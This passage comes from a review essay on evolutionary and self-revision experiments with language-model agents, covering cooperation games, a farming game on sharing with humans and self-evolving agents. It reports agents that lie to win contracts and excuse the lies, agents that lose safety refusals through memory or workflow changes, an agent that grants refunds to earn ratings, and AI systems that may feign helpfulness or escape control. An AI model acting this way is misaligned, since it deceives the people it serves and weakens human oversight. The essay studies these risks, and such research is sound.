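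Over 15 trials of 1,000 generations, agents cooperated 31% of the time on average. Cooperation rose and fell repeatedly. In one trial it stayed near 5% until about generation 300, reached about 75% around generation 850 and fell to 15% about 50 generations later. Before the fall, most agents in the population thrived "in teamwork". Then agents that put their own success first "at all costs" invaded.

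The preprint, Suzuki and Arita (2023), reports ten earlier trials in which agents succeeded in more than one way. Agents whose descriptions contained "thrill-seeker" earned more on average than those with any other word, about 4.0 points a round, and exploited their opponents in 71% of rounds. Agents with the word "propensity" earned about 3.7, probably because the word came from a description of a selfless team player, and agents with that description cooperated with one another.

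This experiment could produce new sentences, but the researchers had decided in advance that every mutation would move a personality towards cooperation or selfishness. A population therefore could not develop an unfamiliar view of, say, privacy or punishment. New wording also didn't always change conduct. The paper lists identical moves for a sentence that valued "collaboration for personal gain" and for the invading sentence, which put success first at all costs, though this may be a misprint.

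### Passing advice to the next generation

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, let agents inherit advice. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds of a donor game. In each round, half of them decided how much of their wealth to give a partner, who received twice that amount. No pair met again, so donors could benefit from giving only by earning a good reputation. Donors could see how the recipient had treated its previous partner, how that partner had behaved in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

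If every agent always gave everything, average wealth would grow by half in the first round of a game and double in each of the other eleven, reaching 30,720 units. After each game, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read their strategies and wrote modified versions for themselves. The researchers ran ten generations five times with each of three models. They then repeated the experiment with an option to punish, in which a donor could give up some wealth to destroy twice as much of the recipient's.

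| Model | Change in donations per generation, best run | Encounters with punishment, when allowed | Wealth when punishment was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% | higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% | much lower |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% | little change |

Only Claude's populations grew richer on average over the generations, and they did so in only three of five runs. In those three, agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation has to start above some threshold. With only five runs, this is a guess, but a small initial difference could plausibly grow when agents copy one another's generosity.

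GPT-4o's agents became less trusting. One sampled strategy from the first generation opened by donating 20%, and one from the tenth opened by donating 6%. Gemini's agents lost wealth by punishing too often. Claude's improvement is harder to interpret because its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times in the roughly 7,200 encounters across five runs. The threat of punishment alone may have encouraged generosity, but Claude's results also varied widely without punishment, so the improvement may be partly due to chance.

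Selection may not have caused all of the growth in generosity. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. As with Kumar's constitutions, the model that rewrites the rules may shift them toward its own tendencies. Vallinder and Hughes propose testing new agents against a fixed population to measure this effect.

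### Reputation and gossip

Later research has looked more closely at how agents judge one another. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents play a donor game in which no pair meets twice, but they can gossip publicly about what others did. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises this work as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read one another's messages before deciding whether to give. It then asks whether agents can discover reputation-based cooperation through training alone, without a language model that already has a concept of reputation. That question bears more directly on whether norms would arise again from scratch.

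*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) had models decide whether a donor deserved a good reputation. Newer models generally applied norms that support more cooperation than earlier models' norms. But nearly all the models' verdicts also depended on the gender and cultural background that the people's names suggested. A population could cooperate well under such judgements and still treat some of its members unfairly.

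*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* has GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one personality trait at a time set to an extreme. The experiment does not include selection, so it can show which traits affect cooperation but not which would spread.

### Cooperation and the rest of ethics

Separate simulations by Zhou, Suzuki and Vallinder, each with co-authors, show that populations of language models can sustain cooperation under competition, but none shows that cooperation is the usual outcome. Cooperation did best when agents could direct their help to relatives, trusted partners or those with a good record, as the theory of cooperation predicts.

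The donor game also counts against the argument for convergence, because the Claude and GPT-4o populations faced the same problem and moved apart. Ten generations may be too few for convergence, but over that period the starting model affected the outcome more than the problem did.

Even reliable cooperation would cover only a small part of human ethics. In the donor game, an agent chooses only how much to give or, in one version, how much to punish. It can't lie, break a promise or read someone's private letters, so selection can't favour or remove rules about these things. The games also leave out anyone who is affected by the agents' choices but can't reward or punish them. Vallinder and Hughes warn against price-fixing of the kind Tian observed.

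The hunter-gatherer world allows more kinds of conduct. In a separate test, agents, like many people, were more likely to give life-saving health points to relatives than to others, even when their instructions told them to care about everyone. Fair division was less common. In a sample of baseline hunts, the agent that made the kill usually didn't share the meat in proportion to what each hunter had contributed.

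The run with the two selfish agents shows how far success within a group can be from ethical conduct. At step 1, before either of them had attacked anyone, a reciprocal agent told the others that the two were threats and proposed, "We should coordinate to eliminate them after we build up HP [health points]." The plan was consistent with the agent's character description (fair, respectful and just towards its allies) because the selfish agents were not allies. Both selfish agents died without leaving children, which counts as a success for the coalition in the simulation. Most people would call it murder, because the agents decided to kill the two for their character rather than for anything they had done.

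## Do principles that benefit humans survive when agents compete and rewrite them?

In the populations described so far, agents gained or lost by how they treated one another, and nobody outside the population had anything at stake. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) adds humans who depend on the agents and can do nothing for them in return, so it tests whose interests count under evolved principles. Sharing with humans slows an agent's growth, and Chassang asks which written principles can keep agents sharing anyway.

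A mathematical version of the problem has a solution, but in simulations with language models, every set of principles that Chassang tried eroded. The best set still kept humans' average share more than twice as high as a plain instruction to share did.

### The farming game

Half of the agents run barley farms and half run hops farms. Each round has three steps:

1. **Planting.** Each farm chooses between two seeds, which determine the size of its harvest.
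2. **Trading.** Each barley farm meets a randomly chosen hops farm. If both agree to trade, they turn their crops into beer. If either refuses, the deal fails.
3. **Expansion.** Each farm decides how much of its beer to send to humans and invests the rest in growth.

Some farms then close and new ones replace them. The more beer a farm has invested, the better its chance of winning a new farm, which inherits its principles. Humans drink their beer and have no other role. Fitness here does not reward the result people want, unlike the score Kumar and colleagues used to evolve their constitution.

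Group selection can't preserve sharing with humans here either. Farms that share give beer to humans, who are outside the population, so a population of only generous farms has less to invest than a population of selfish ones.

### Why sharing declines

In the mathematical version, every successful trade gives a farm one unit of beer. The fitness of a type of farm, *x*, is the beer it keeps:

*f*(*x*) = (1 − *s*(*x*)) × *T*(*x*)

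Here *s*(*x*) is the share that this type sends to humans and *T*(*x*) is the chance that its trades succeed. If μ(*x*) is the type's share of the population and *f̄* is the average fitness of all farms, then

rate of change of μ(*x*) = μ(*x*) × (*f*(*x*) − *f̄*) ÷ *f̄*

This is the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory. Types with above-average fitness become more common and the others become rarer.

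Suppose 90% of farms are altruists that send half their beer to humans, 10% keep everything, and all farms trade with each other. The altruists have a fitness of 0.5 and the selfish farms have a fitness of 1, so the average is 0.55. The selfish share grows by 0.1 × (1 − 0.55) ÷ 0.55, or about 0.08 per unit of time, and the altruists' share shrinks at the same rate.

In the simulations with language models, 40 of the 100 farms change hands each round. At that rate, ignoring chance, the descendants of a single selfish farm would outnumber the altruists after 15 rounds.

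### Rules that nobody checks

Farms can counter those that don't share with humans by refusing to trade with them. An "altruistic enforcer" shares with humans and trades only with farms that also share. A stricter farm might also require its partners to be enforcers, and an even stricter one might require them to check that their own partners are enforcers.

Chassang's Proposition 1 shows that no finite chain of such rules is evolutionarily stable while humans still receive beer. If a mutant farm that shares but trades with anyone enters a population of enforcers, all its partners share, so it does exactly as well as the enforcers and selection does not remove it. If such farms become common, a selfish farm can find partners again. Requiring farms to trade only with enforcers solves this problem, but nobody checks whether farms follow the new requirement. However long the chain is, a farm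 can drop the last rule without doing worse.

The second part of the proposition is that a population of purely selfish farms is evolutionarily stable. A lone altruist in that population gives away beer while its rivals invest theirs, and a lone farm that refuses selfish partners has nobody to trade with.

### A rule that protects itself

Principles that benefit humans can survive competition if they also require agents to enforce them. A "norm enforcer" shares, checks that its partners share, and rejects any partner whose rules are weaker than its own. Those rules include the requirement to check and reject partners, so a mutant that drops any part of the constitution loses all its trade with norm enforcers. Proposition 2 shows that a population of norm enforcers is evolutionarily stable and keeps supplying humans.

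The protection has a limit. Let *u* be the selfish fraction of the population and *s* the share that norm enforcers send to humans. Each type now trades only with its own kind, so fitness is

- (1 − *s*) × (1 − *u*) for norm enforcers
- *u* for selfish farms

Suppose norm enforcers share half their beer. When 10% of farms are selfish, norm enforcers have a fitness of 0.45 and selfish farms have 0.10, so the selfish farms die out. When a third are selfish, both have a fitness of one third. When more than a third are selfish, the selfish farms grow faster and the norm enforcers disappear.

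If norm enforcers give humans a share *s* of their beer, the tipping point is (1 − *s*) ÷ (2 − *s*), so a more generous norm is easier to overturn. Enforcers that gave 10% could withstand a selfish minority of up to 47%, but those that gave 80% would lose once 17% of farms were selfish.

### What repeated mutation does

Evolutionary stability means resisting one small invasion, but in a finite population mutants keep appearing, and by chance they can become numerous enough to pass the tipping point. Economists therefore use a second test, stochastic stability. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mutations become extremely rare.

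Norm enforcers fail this test. Chassang considers a population of *N* farms that replaces one farm at a time, where norm enforcers and selfish farms are equally likely to mutate into each other. The chance that one selfish mutant's descendants take over a population of enforcers is

1 ÷ (2 − *s*)^(*N* − 1)

and the chance that one enforcer's descendants take over a selfish population is

((1 − *s*) ÷ (2 − *s*))^(*N* − 1)

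With ten farms and half the beer shared, these chances are about 2.6% and 0.005%. A selfish takeover is 512 times as likely as the reverse, so in the long run enforcers make up only 1/513 of the population, or about 0.2%. Proposition 3 gives the general formula for this share:

(1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) ÷ (1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1))

With 20 farms the figure is about 0.0002%, because a selfish group needs to reach only a third of the population to win, while enforcers starting from nothing need to reach two thirds.

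These figures describe where the population spends its time but not how quickly it gets there. With 100 farms, a single selfish mutant would have about four chances in a billion billion of taking over. If mutants appeared one at a time, a population that size could stay generous for an extremely long time. Proposition 3 therefore can't explain a collapse within 100 rounds unless many farms change their principles at about the same time.

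### Enforcing a norm only when it can win

Chassang's solution is a "pragmatic norm enforcer", which changes its behaviour according to how common its own type is. When pragmatic farms are in the minority, they trade with everyone and send nothing to humans, just as selfish farms do. Once they have a large enough majority, they refuse to trade with selfish farms and start to share with humans. They share the full amount only when their majority is larger still.

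Pragmatic farms that share up to half their beer need to wait until they make up at least two thirds of the population before they start sharing. If they wait, they never grow more slowly than selfish farms, whatever the mix of farms. Proposition 4 shows that, as mutations become rare, the population then spends at least half its time with every farm pragmatic and humans receiving their full share.

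Chassang also calculated the long-run result for 30 farms when plain altruists can appear as well. With a mutation rate of 0.1%, non-selfish farms made up 99.2% of the population under pragmatic enforcement and about 0.5% under the other two kinds of enforcement. With a mutation rate of 10%, the shares were 65.7% and about 34%. These figures overstate what humans receive, because they count pragmatic farms as non-selfish even in periods when those farms send humans nothing.

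The guarantee of "at least half" also assumes that selfish farms rediscover the norm as often as pragmatic farms forget it. Chassang acknowledges that this is probably optimistic, since there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it exactly. If forgetting were ten times as likely as rediscovery, the guarantee would fall from half of the time to one eleventh.

Chassang defends letting a duty lapse whenever too few others observe it, even though this may make it seem like less of a duty. The argument is that a principle can survive better if its followers relax it in bad conditions than if they keep to it and die out. Human norms make similar allowances, but usually to protect the people burdened by the duty, whereas here the humans who were meant to benefit go without.

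### Farms run by language models

In the main simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. All the farms in a run started with the same constitution, and Chassang did ten runs with each of the four constitutions.

| Starting constitution | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Altruist | return at least 50% of the beer to humans |
| Altruistic enforcer | the same, and reject partners who don't commit to returning at least 40% |
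| Norm enforcer | the same, and reject partners who aren't selective about their own partners, including by a rule like this one |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | return 50% if the partner commits to sharing with humans and 30% otherwise; apply all the trading rules only if humans received more than 40% of the beer in the last round |

Each constitution also instructed farms to avoid rotten seeds. The pragmatic version is more generous to humans than the mathematical version, because under it farms should give humans 30% even when they meet a selfish partner. It also relies on the partner's commitments and the average share sent to humans, which farms could plausibly observe, instead of an exact count of each type.

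The main measure is the alignment share, which is the beer sent to humans divided by all the beer produced. The appendix charts label it the share of beer returned to humans. The altruists sent humans 2,371 of 17,016 units, or 13.9%. The table also includes ten runs per constitution with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and two single runs per constitution with GPT-5-mini.

| Starting constitution | Alignment share, GPT-6 Luna | Alignment share, Qwen3-8B | Beer to humans, Qwen3-8B | Alignment share, GPT-5-mini |
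|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 16.9% | 2,377 | 16.3%, 19.1% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 25.2% | 3,473 | 22.1%, 28.5% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 27.1% | 3,649 | 30.2%, 26.0% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 34.4% | 4,741 | 42.1%, 39.9% |

Pragmatic enforcers came first and altruists came last with every model, so the broad ranking is fairly secure. The advantage of norm enforcers over ordinary enforcers is less secure, because it was small with Qwen3-8B and reversed in one of the GPT-5-mini comparisons. Chassang describes these two types as similar in total benefit to humans.

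Humans fared worse by the end of the runs than the averages suggest. In the last 20 rounds, they received only about 6% of the beer under the first three constitutions, all of which had initially called for giving them at least half. Recursive enforcement is evolutionarily stable in the mathematics, but in practice it only delayed the decline. The alignment share also fell over time under pragmatic enforcement.

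Enforcement can also waste beer. In one set of GPT-5-mini runs, pragmatic farms refused so many trades that they produced only 12,448 units, while altruists produced 16,051. Humans still received 62% more beer from the pragmatic farms, but the supply rose and fell sharply as the farms tightened and relaxed their rules. Chassang suggests that savings might reduce these swings. With Qwen3-8B, pragmatic farms produced almost as much beer as altruists, so the size of the loss depends on the model.

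### How the principles faded

Farms revise their constitutions at the end of each round. First, each farm has a 25% chance of a random rewrite, in which the model replaces one principle using only the record of the latest round. The model then revises every farm's whole constitution. It is instructed to keep existing information unless it can merge it without loss, and to add useful observations, especially about which seeds grow well.

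A farm's constitution is its only memory and can hold ten principles of up to 50 words each, so a duty to humans takes up space that could hold practical knowledge. Each farm has to learn which of five seed colours yields the most. Recording this in a principle increases the harvest, while a principle about sharing only reduces what the farm can invest.

Few constitutions became openly selfish. In the late rounds of the GPT-5-mini runs, many still mentioned humans or required a little sharing. But commitments became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by advice about growth and seeds. Chassang compares this to a company that still lists public duties in its documents long after it began making its decisions based on profit.

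The wording of these constitutions therefore stayed closer to human norms than the farms' behavior did. This gap is easy to measure in this game because every unit of beer goes either to humans or to expansion.

The enforcement rules also allowed contributions to fall gradually. Farms started out returning 50%, but enforcers accepted any partner that promised 40%. A farm that cut its contribution to 40% would lose no trade and would have 20% more to invest than a farm still returning 50% (60 units rather than 50). Enforcement could punish open selfishness and still allow this first cut. Once most farms had made it, a further random change could start the next one.

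Strict rules may have another drawback. In the earlier GPT-5-mini runs, populations that began as norm enforcers ended up sharing less than those that began as altruists or ordinary enforcers. Chassang suggests that strong enforcement keeps out mild invaders, so the invaders that eventually succeed are more selfish. This idea rests on only one run of each constitution.

### How much did the design contribute?

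Chassang imposed the 25% rewriting rate and the rapid turnover of farms to speed up evolution and reduce the cost of the simulations. Rewriting at this rate could remove many farms' sharing rules even if losing them brought no advantage. If a random rewrite is equally likely to hit any of ten slots, a farm has a 2.5% chance of losing its sharing rule each round. If nothing restored the rule, a third of the farms would have lost it after about 16 rounds. A third is also the tipping point for a norm of sharing half.

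This probably explains why the norm enforcers collapsed within 100 rounds even though lone mutants would almost never defeat them. Enforcement slows the process by cutting off farms that lose the rule, but revising the whole constitution can add to the losses. The simulations are therefore good evidence that sharing is fragile when farms keep overwriting their rules, but we can't infer from them how long it would last among agents that rarely changed their principles.

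The farming game results also don't separate the effect of selection from the tendencies of the model that rewrites the principles. Pilgrim and colleagues separated the two by also running their experiment without selection. In eight of the ten runs of their token market with selection, the whole final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the ten runs without it. A similar control for the farming game would hand out new farms at random and leave the revision process unchanged. If sharing fell just as fast, competition would not be the main cause.

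Unlike Pilgrim's agents, the farming agents are also told that investing beer can win them new farms, and the record they use to revise their constitutions includes how many they won. A model could work out that sharing slows growth and weaken the sharing rule on purpose, in which case selection would only partly explain the change.

The comparison between the four constitutions is more reliable because all of them went through the same process, but they differ in more than their method of enforcement. The altruist constitution has one rule about humans and the pragmatic one has three, so a single rewrite is less likely to remove every mention of humans from the pragmatic one. Pragmatic farms also learn how much beer humans received in the last round, which may remind the model that this matters. A fairer test would include a constitution with three rules about sharing and none about trade.

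### When agents can't see each other's rules

All enforcement in the game relies on partners seeing each other's constitutions. GPT-6 Luna could judge a partner from its constitution, while Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini needed summaries. The program supplied this information, so a farm could not lie about its rules. Real agents could publish one set of principles and act on another, much as the agents in Ying's bidding experiment misrepresented what they could do.

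Chassang accepts that publishing a constitution doesn't guarantee that an agent follows it, but points out that people judge one another's morals without seeing inside one another's heads. Chassang thinks requiring agents to post their broad principles would be a useful first step. Refusing to trade also puts pressure on agents only while they need one another. A boycott wouldn't hurt a firm that could grow both crops and brew beer by itself.

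Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show that small gaps in what buyers know can have large effects. In their model of a market economy, machines produce both goods for people and more machines. Each machine's software sets *h*, the number of copies the machine makes of itself before it turns to consumer goods. The best machine for people has an *h* of 1, which means it replaces itself and then spends the rest of its capacity on goods. Unlike the humans in the farming game, people in this model still have power over the machines. They decide how much electricity each machine gets, and prices determine which machines are worth running.

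If buyers can see *h* perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much. Firms then can't profit from running those machines, so the efficient economy can be evolutionarily stable. If buyers can't see *h* at all, a machine that makes extra copies of itself gets as much electricity as any other and outgrows the rest. The only stable outcome is then that machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

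Ely and Szentes's main theorem covers the cases in between, where buyers see the number of copies with some random error. It proves that consumption still falls to zero, however small the error. Suppose the error is never more than 0.1 and becomes steadily rarer towards that limit. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then gives a reading too high for an honest machine only 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers scrap all its copies whenever that happens, it leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, copies on average. An honest machine leaves one, so the cheat spreads. A machine that made 1.02 copies would be caught 2% of the time and would leave slightly less than one on average.

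Small departures from what people want, such as a farm cutting its contribution from 50% to 40%, are therefore more dangerous in this model than large ones. But the theorem is less general than it sounds, because the proof only works if errors near the limit are very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine making 1.01 copies would be caught 5% of the time. If buyers scrapped the copies that were caught, it would leave only about 0.96 copies and die out. The theorem also doesn't show how long an economy would take to reach the stable outcome it identifies.

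Chassang's results and Ely and Szentes's results are both pessimistic, but for different reasons. Humans have no power in the farming game, although the agents can see one another's rules. In the machine economy, humans do have power but can't observe quite enough to use it well.

### When humans can reward the agents that help them

The farming game's most important assumption is that humans are powerless. People still choose which AI systems to run and copy. This is the main reply to Hendrycks's warning, which *The Selfish Machine* accepts only for AI systems that reproduce without human supervision. The farming game describes that situation, so its results are weak evidence about agents whose owners can still withdraw them.

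But existing human control has gaps. Chassang cites the 2026 intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models turning to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a situation between full control and none. Copies of an AI system that share weights and computers can all fail at once, and people may then choose to restore the systems that have helped them. Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times but makes it more likely to be restored after such a failure.

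Suppose a selfish lineage doubles in each of nine normal periods and then loses 99% of its copies in a shared failure. Over the ten periods it grows about fivefold. A lineage that uses some of its resources to help people might grow by 80% in each normal period but lose half its copies in the failure, because people restore the rest. It would grow about 99-fold over the same ten periods, so selection would favour it even though it grew more slowly in nine of them.

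Selection favours helpful AI systems only if people direct their support to the systems that helped. If helpful AI makes people richer and they spend the money supporting every AI system equally, selfish lineages gain as much as helpful ones without giving anything up to help. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours no helpfulness at all if people identify the helpful systems too inaccurately, or if AI systems become too good at restoring themselves. The advantage of helping can also fade when there are so many AI systems that people can restore only a small fraction of them.

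Selection may also favour some helpfulness, but too little for people to survive. Punishing selfish systems doesn't reliably solve this. When people judge systems imperfectly, a very strong penalty can make looking helpful or escaping control more rewarding than helping. Systems that became helpful under restrictions can become less so once people lift them, unless other rewards still favour helping.

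People, too, may stop checking how AI systems behave. Checking takes effort, while everyone benefits from the helpfulness it encourages, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. If fewer people check, AI systems have less reason to help, which makes checking less worthwhile. The farms' enforcement rules failed in the same way, because a farm could stop checking its partners and still benefit from others' checks.

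## What happens to honesty and safety when agents revise themselves from experience?

Chassang's farms competed to leave successors, but agents can also revise themselves from experience without such selection. In experiments, agents that did this usually got better at their tasks but became less honest or less careful. It is less clear how much of this decline the self-revision caused, and whether the agents had adopted new principles or only lost some of their trained caution.

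### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise everything the client wants. A client agent reads the bidders' public claims and picks a winner. An auditor agent, which also has access to the bidders' real costs and abilities, counts the false claims but never reports them to the client. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor.

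The first bidder in each pair then revised itself once by reviewing a session, working out why it had won or lost, and rewriting its own instructions. The table shows the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before | Contracts won, after | Deceptive turns, before | Deceptive turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
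| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

After the revision, all six models won more contracts and lied in a larger share of their turns. Permission to deceive then made little difference to GPT-5's success. With permission, it won 46% of contracts and deceived in 86% of its turns.

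The gain in contracts may be smaller than it looks. The "before" figures are identical to those from a separate test in which each bidder made a single proposal. GPT-5 won 6% of the contracts in that test as the first bidder and 4% as the second, so the client apparently chose neither bidder about 90% of the time, although its instructions told it to name a winner. In longer debates between two bidders, it always chose one. If the client rejected both bidders less often after the revision, wins would have risen even if the lies were no better. The "before" figures for deception are also puzzling. In a one-turn session, the share of deceptive turns should equal the share of sessions with a falsehood, but for GPT-5 these are 64% and 94%.

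Ying and colleagues also steered some revisions towards honesty and others towards deception, testing Gemini, Kimi and Qwen on only ten scenarios. The bidders' basic instructions still permitted deception. Gemini won every contract when its revisions were steered towards honesty, a result at odds with the paper's subtitle, "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins".

However, these agents weren't honest. Gemini and Kimi deceived in only about 40% of their turns, but the auditor counted 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty demands, but they define the count as the number of distinct false claims, so the agents told more lies in fewer deceptive turns. The experiment therefore can't show how a truthful bidder would have done.

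The agents could mostly tell when they had been deceptive. When they assessed their own statements after unguided or honesty-guided revision, they recognised all the deception the auditor had found. After deception-guided revision, Gemini recognised only 67% of it and Qwen 70%. Some agents admitted a lie and excused it. One called a false statement about its budget "a necessary strategic move", and another pointed out that its instructions were to win. Their verdicts about what counts as deception still matched human norms reasonably well, although their conduct did not.

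### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as "an evolutionarily stable strategy". Their experiment doesn't test this, because each agent made only one revision, no agent was copied, and nobody added a few honest bidders to a group of liars to see whether honesty would spread.

"Emerged" is also doubtful, because at least 84% of sessions contained a falsehood before any revision. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports similar deception among agents that had not evolved. In a game about managing shared natural resources, agents announced what they would do next and then did something else 44% of the time without permission to lie, and 65% of the time with it. Some of those mismatches may have been changes of plan rather than lies.

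GPT-4o's double role is a smaller problem than it seems. Two human experts reviewed 50 of the bidding sessions, agreed with its choice of winner 96% of the time, and largely agreed with it about which turns contained falsehoods. But the experts chose winners from the same unchecked claims, so their agreement suggests only that people would have believed the same lies. A real client would find out on day 15 that the shop wasn't ready, and might warn others. The simulated client never finds out, so the only risk in lying is that a rival will challenge the lie during a debate.

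In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) ran the kind of invasion test that the bidding study lacks. They gave each copy of Gemma-3-12B a benevolent, neutral or deceptive persona. Pairs played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and could message each other every round. The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate.

In this game, benevolent agents earned more than deceivers against either type of partner. With a benevolent partner, a benevolent agent averaged 1.90 points a round and a deceiver 1.63. With a deceiving partner, a benevolent agent averaged 1.68 and a deceiver 1.45. A few deceivers therefore could not spread among benevolent agents, but benevolence could spread among deceivers. Agents could protect themselves by refusing to cooperate with a partner who had cheated them.

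In a second game, four agents chose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up the waste that stops apples from growing. One deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 points a round, while the benevolent agents earned 1.38 each. The deceiver often promised to clean and then harvested, and the others couldn't keep it away from the apples. When the agents couldn't send messages, its advantage was much smaller, at 3.76 to 2.14. A lone benevolent agent among three deceivers did badly.

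Whether deception is stable can therefore depend on whether victims can stop dealing with the liar. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) likewise found stable outcomes for both cooperative and deceptive agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Clients in the bidding market can't identify a liar and avoid it next time, so deception might well be stable there, though this hasn't been tested. Such a result would apply to markets without memory or inspection, whereas most human markets have some of both.

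### Four routes to misevolution

Agents can become less safe even without competition. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines "misevolution" as self-evolution that leads to unintended and harmful behaviour. The paper studies four things an agent can change: its model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

| What changed | How | Before | After |
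|---|---|---|---|
| Model | training on tasks it generated for itself | higher safety scores | lower scores for every model tested |
| Memory | notes on strategies from past coding work | refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests | refused 54.4% |
| Tools | writing programs and reusing them | not measured | unsafe in 65.5% of test cases |
| Workflow | automatic search for steps that solve more coding problems | refused 36.3% of harmful coding requests | refused 5.6% |

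The decline in the first row was gradual. Shao and colleagues measured two models every ten steps over 200 steps of self-training, and the share of safe answers drifted downwards. An agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training, but did neither afterwards. A short course of safety training repaired little of the damage, raising one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where the model had started. Several of the models had not been through the usual post-training, so they had less trained safety behaviour to lose.

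The memory result is the most striking because Qwen3-Coder-480B's weights did not change. The model only received notes it had written while fixing ordinary software bugs, yet the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When Shao and colleagues told it to treat the notes as references and make its own decision, its refusal rate rose to 66.9%, regaining about a quarter of what it had lost.

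Memory could also lead agents to please people at the expense of those people's interests. In one simulation, a customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to use refunds to earn good ratings. By round 60, its score on ten test questions had fallen sharply. In a larger set of 40 cases, most of the leading models repeated what had succeeded before, against the interests of a customer or employer, more than 60% of the time. They never did so without the memories. But the researchers had written these memories by hand, so this test shows how agents use a misleading record, not how often they would produce one.

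The figures for tools can't show a decline, because there is no earlier measurement to compare them with. Agents also usually failed to notice malicious code hidden in software from the internet. The best model rejected only 7.3% of such programs, but it rejected 69.0% when asked to check for safety first. Checking for safety looks more like a precaution the agents never took by default than one they lost through evolution.

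The evolved workflow may have discarded most of the model's refusals without making the model any less willing to refuse. It asked the model for three separate answers and then picked one, and Shao and colleagues found that it tended to pick the most detailed. For a harmful request, a detailed answer is usually worse than a vague one, and a refusal contains hardly any detail. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time, three independent attempts will all be refusals only 4.8% of the time (0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363), which is close to the observed 5.6%.

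### How harmless experience lowers safety

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents built on seven models store experience in memory from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. All seven carried out more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks.

Long prompts can distract a model regardless of their content, so the researchers also replaced the stored experience with extra description of the same length. The table shows how often five of the models carried out harmful requests while using a web browser.

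| Model | Before | With stored experience | With extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the experience therefore caused most of the change. Zhao and colleagues explain this as a bias towards action. Harmless tasks rarely give an agent a reason to refuse, so its memory fills with examples of carrying out tasks and contains almost none of declining them. Retrieving more of these examples made GPT-4o less safe, even though each one was harmless. Safety showed no sign of recovering in runs of more than 800 steps.

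Adding refusals to the memory limited the damage, but the agents then began to refuse harmless requests too. They seemed to be copying the general tendency of their records without learning when a refusal was appropriate.

Some of the measured decline in safety came from agents becoming more competent rather than less cautious. The researchers read through the cases in which an agent had acted safely before and unsafely afterwards. In a simulated household test, 39% of Claude's cases came mainly from better formatting. Claude had previously been safe on those tasks by accident, because it failed to give its commands in a form the program accepted. It then learned the correct form from its memories.

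### Rules that agents wrote for themselves

Comparing an agent's average safety before and after it updates itself doesn't show which update caused a particular failure. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to trace failures more closely to their causes. Their agents work as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first completes everyday tasks and may update its standing instructions, how it manages memory, or its tools and skills. The researchers then switch off updates and give it new tasks that carry a safety risk. An otherwise identical agent that never updated itself does the same tasks.

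The evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%) and the twins failed none. They also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%. The contrast in safety is much less striking than it looks, because Das and colleagues searched for it. They started with tests that an unevolved agent passed, then rewrote each one up to five times to find a version that the evolved agent failed and its twin passed. The twins' perfect score is largely a result of this selection. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they warn that these cases may not be representative.

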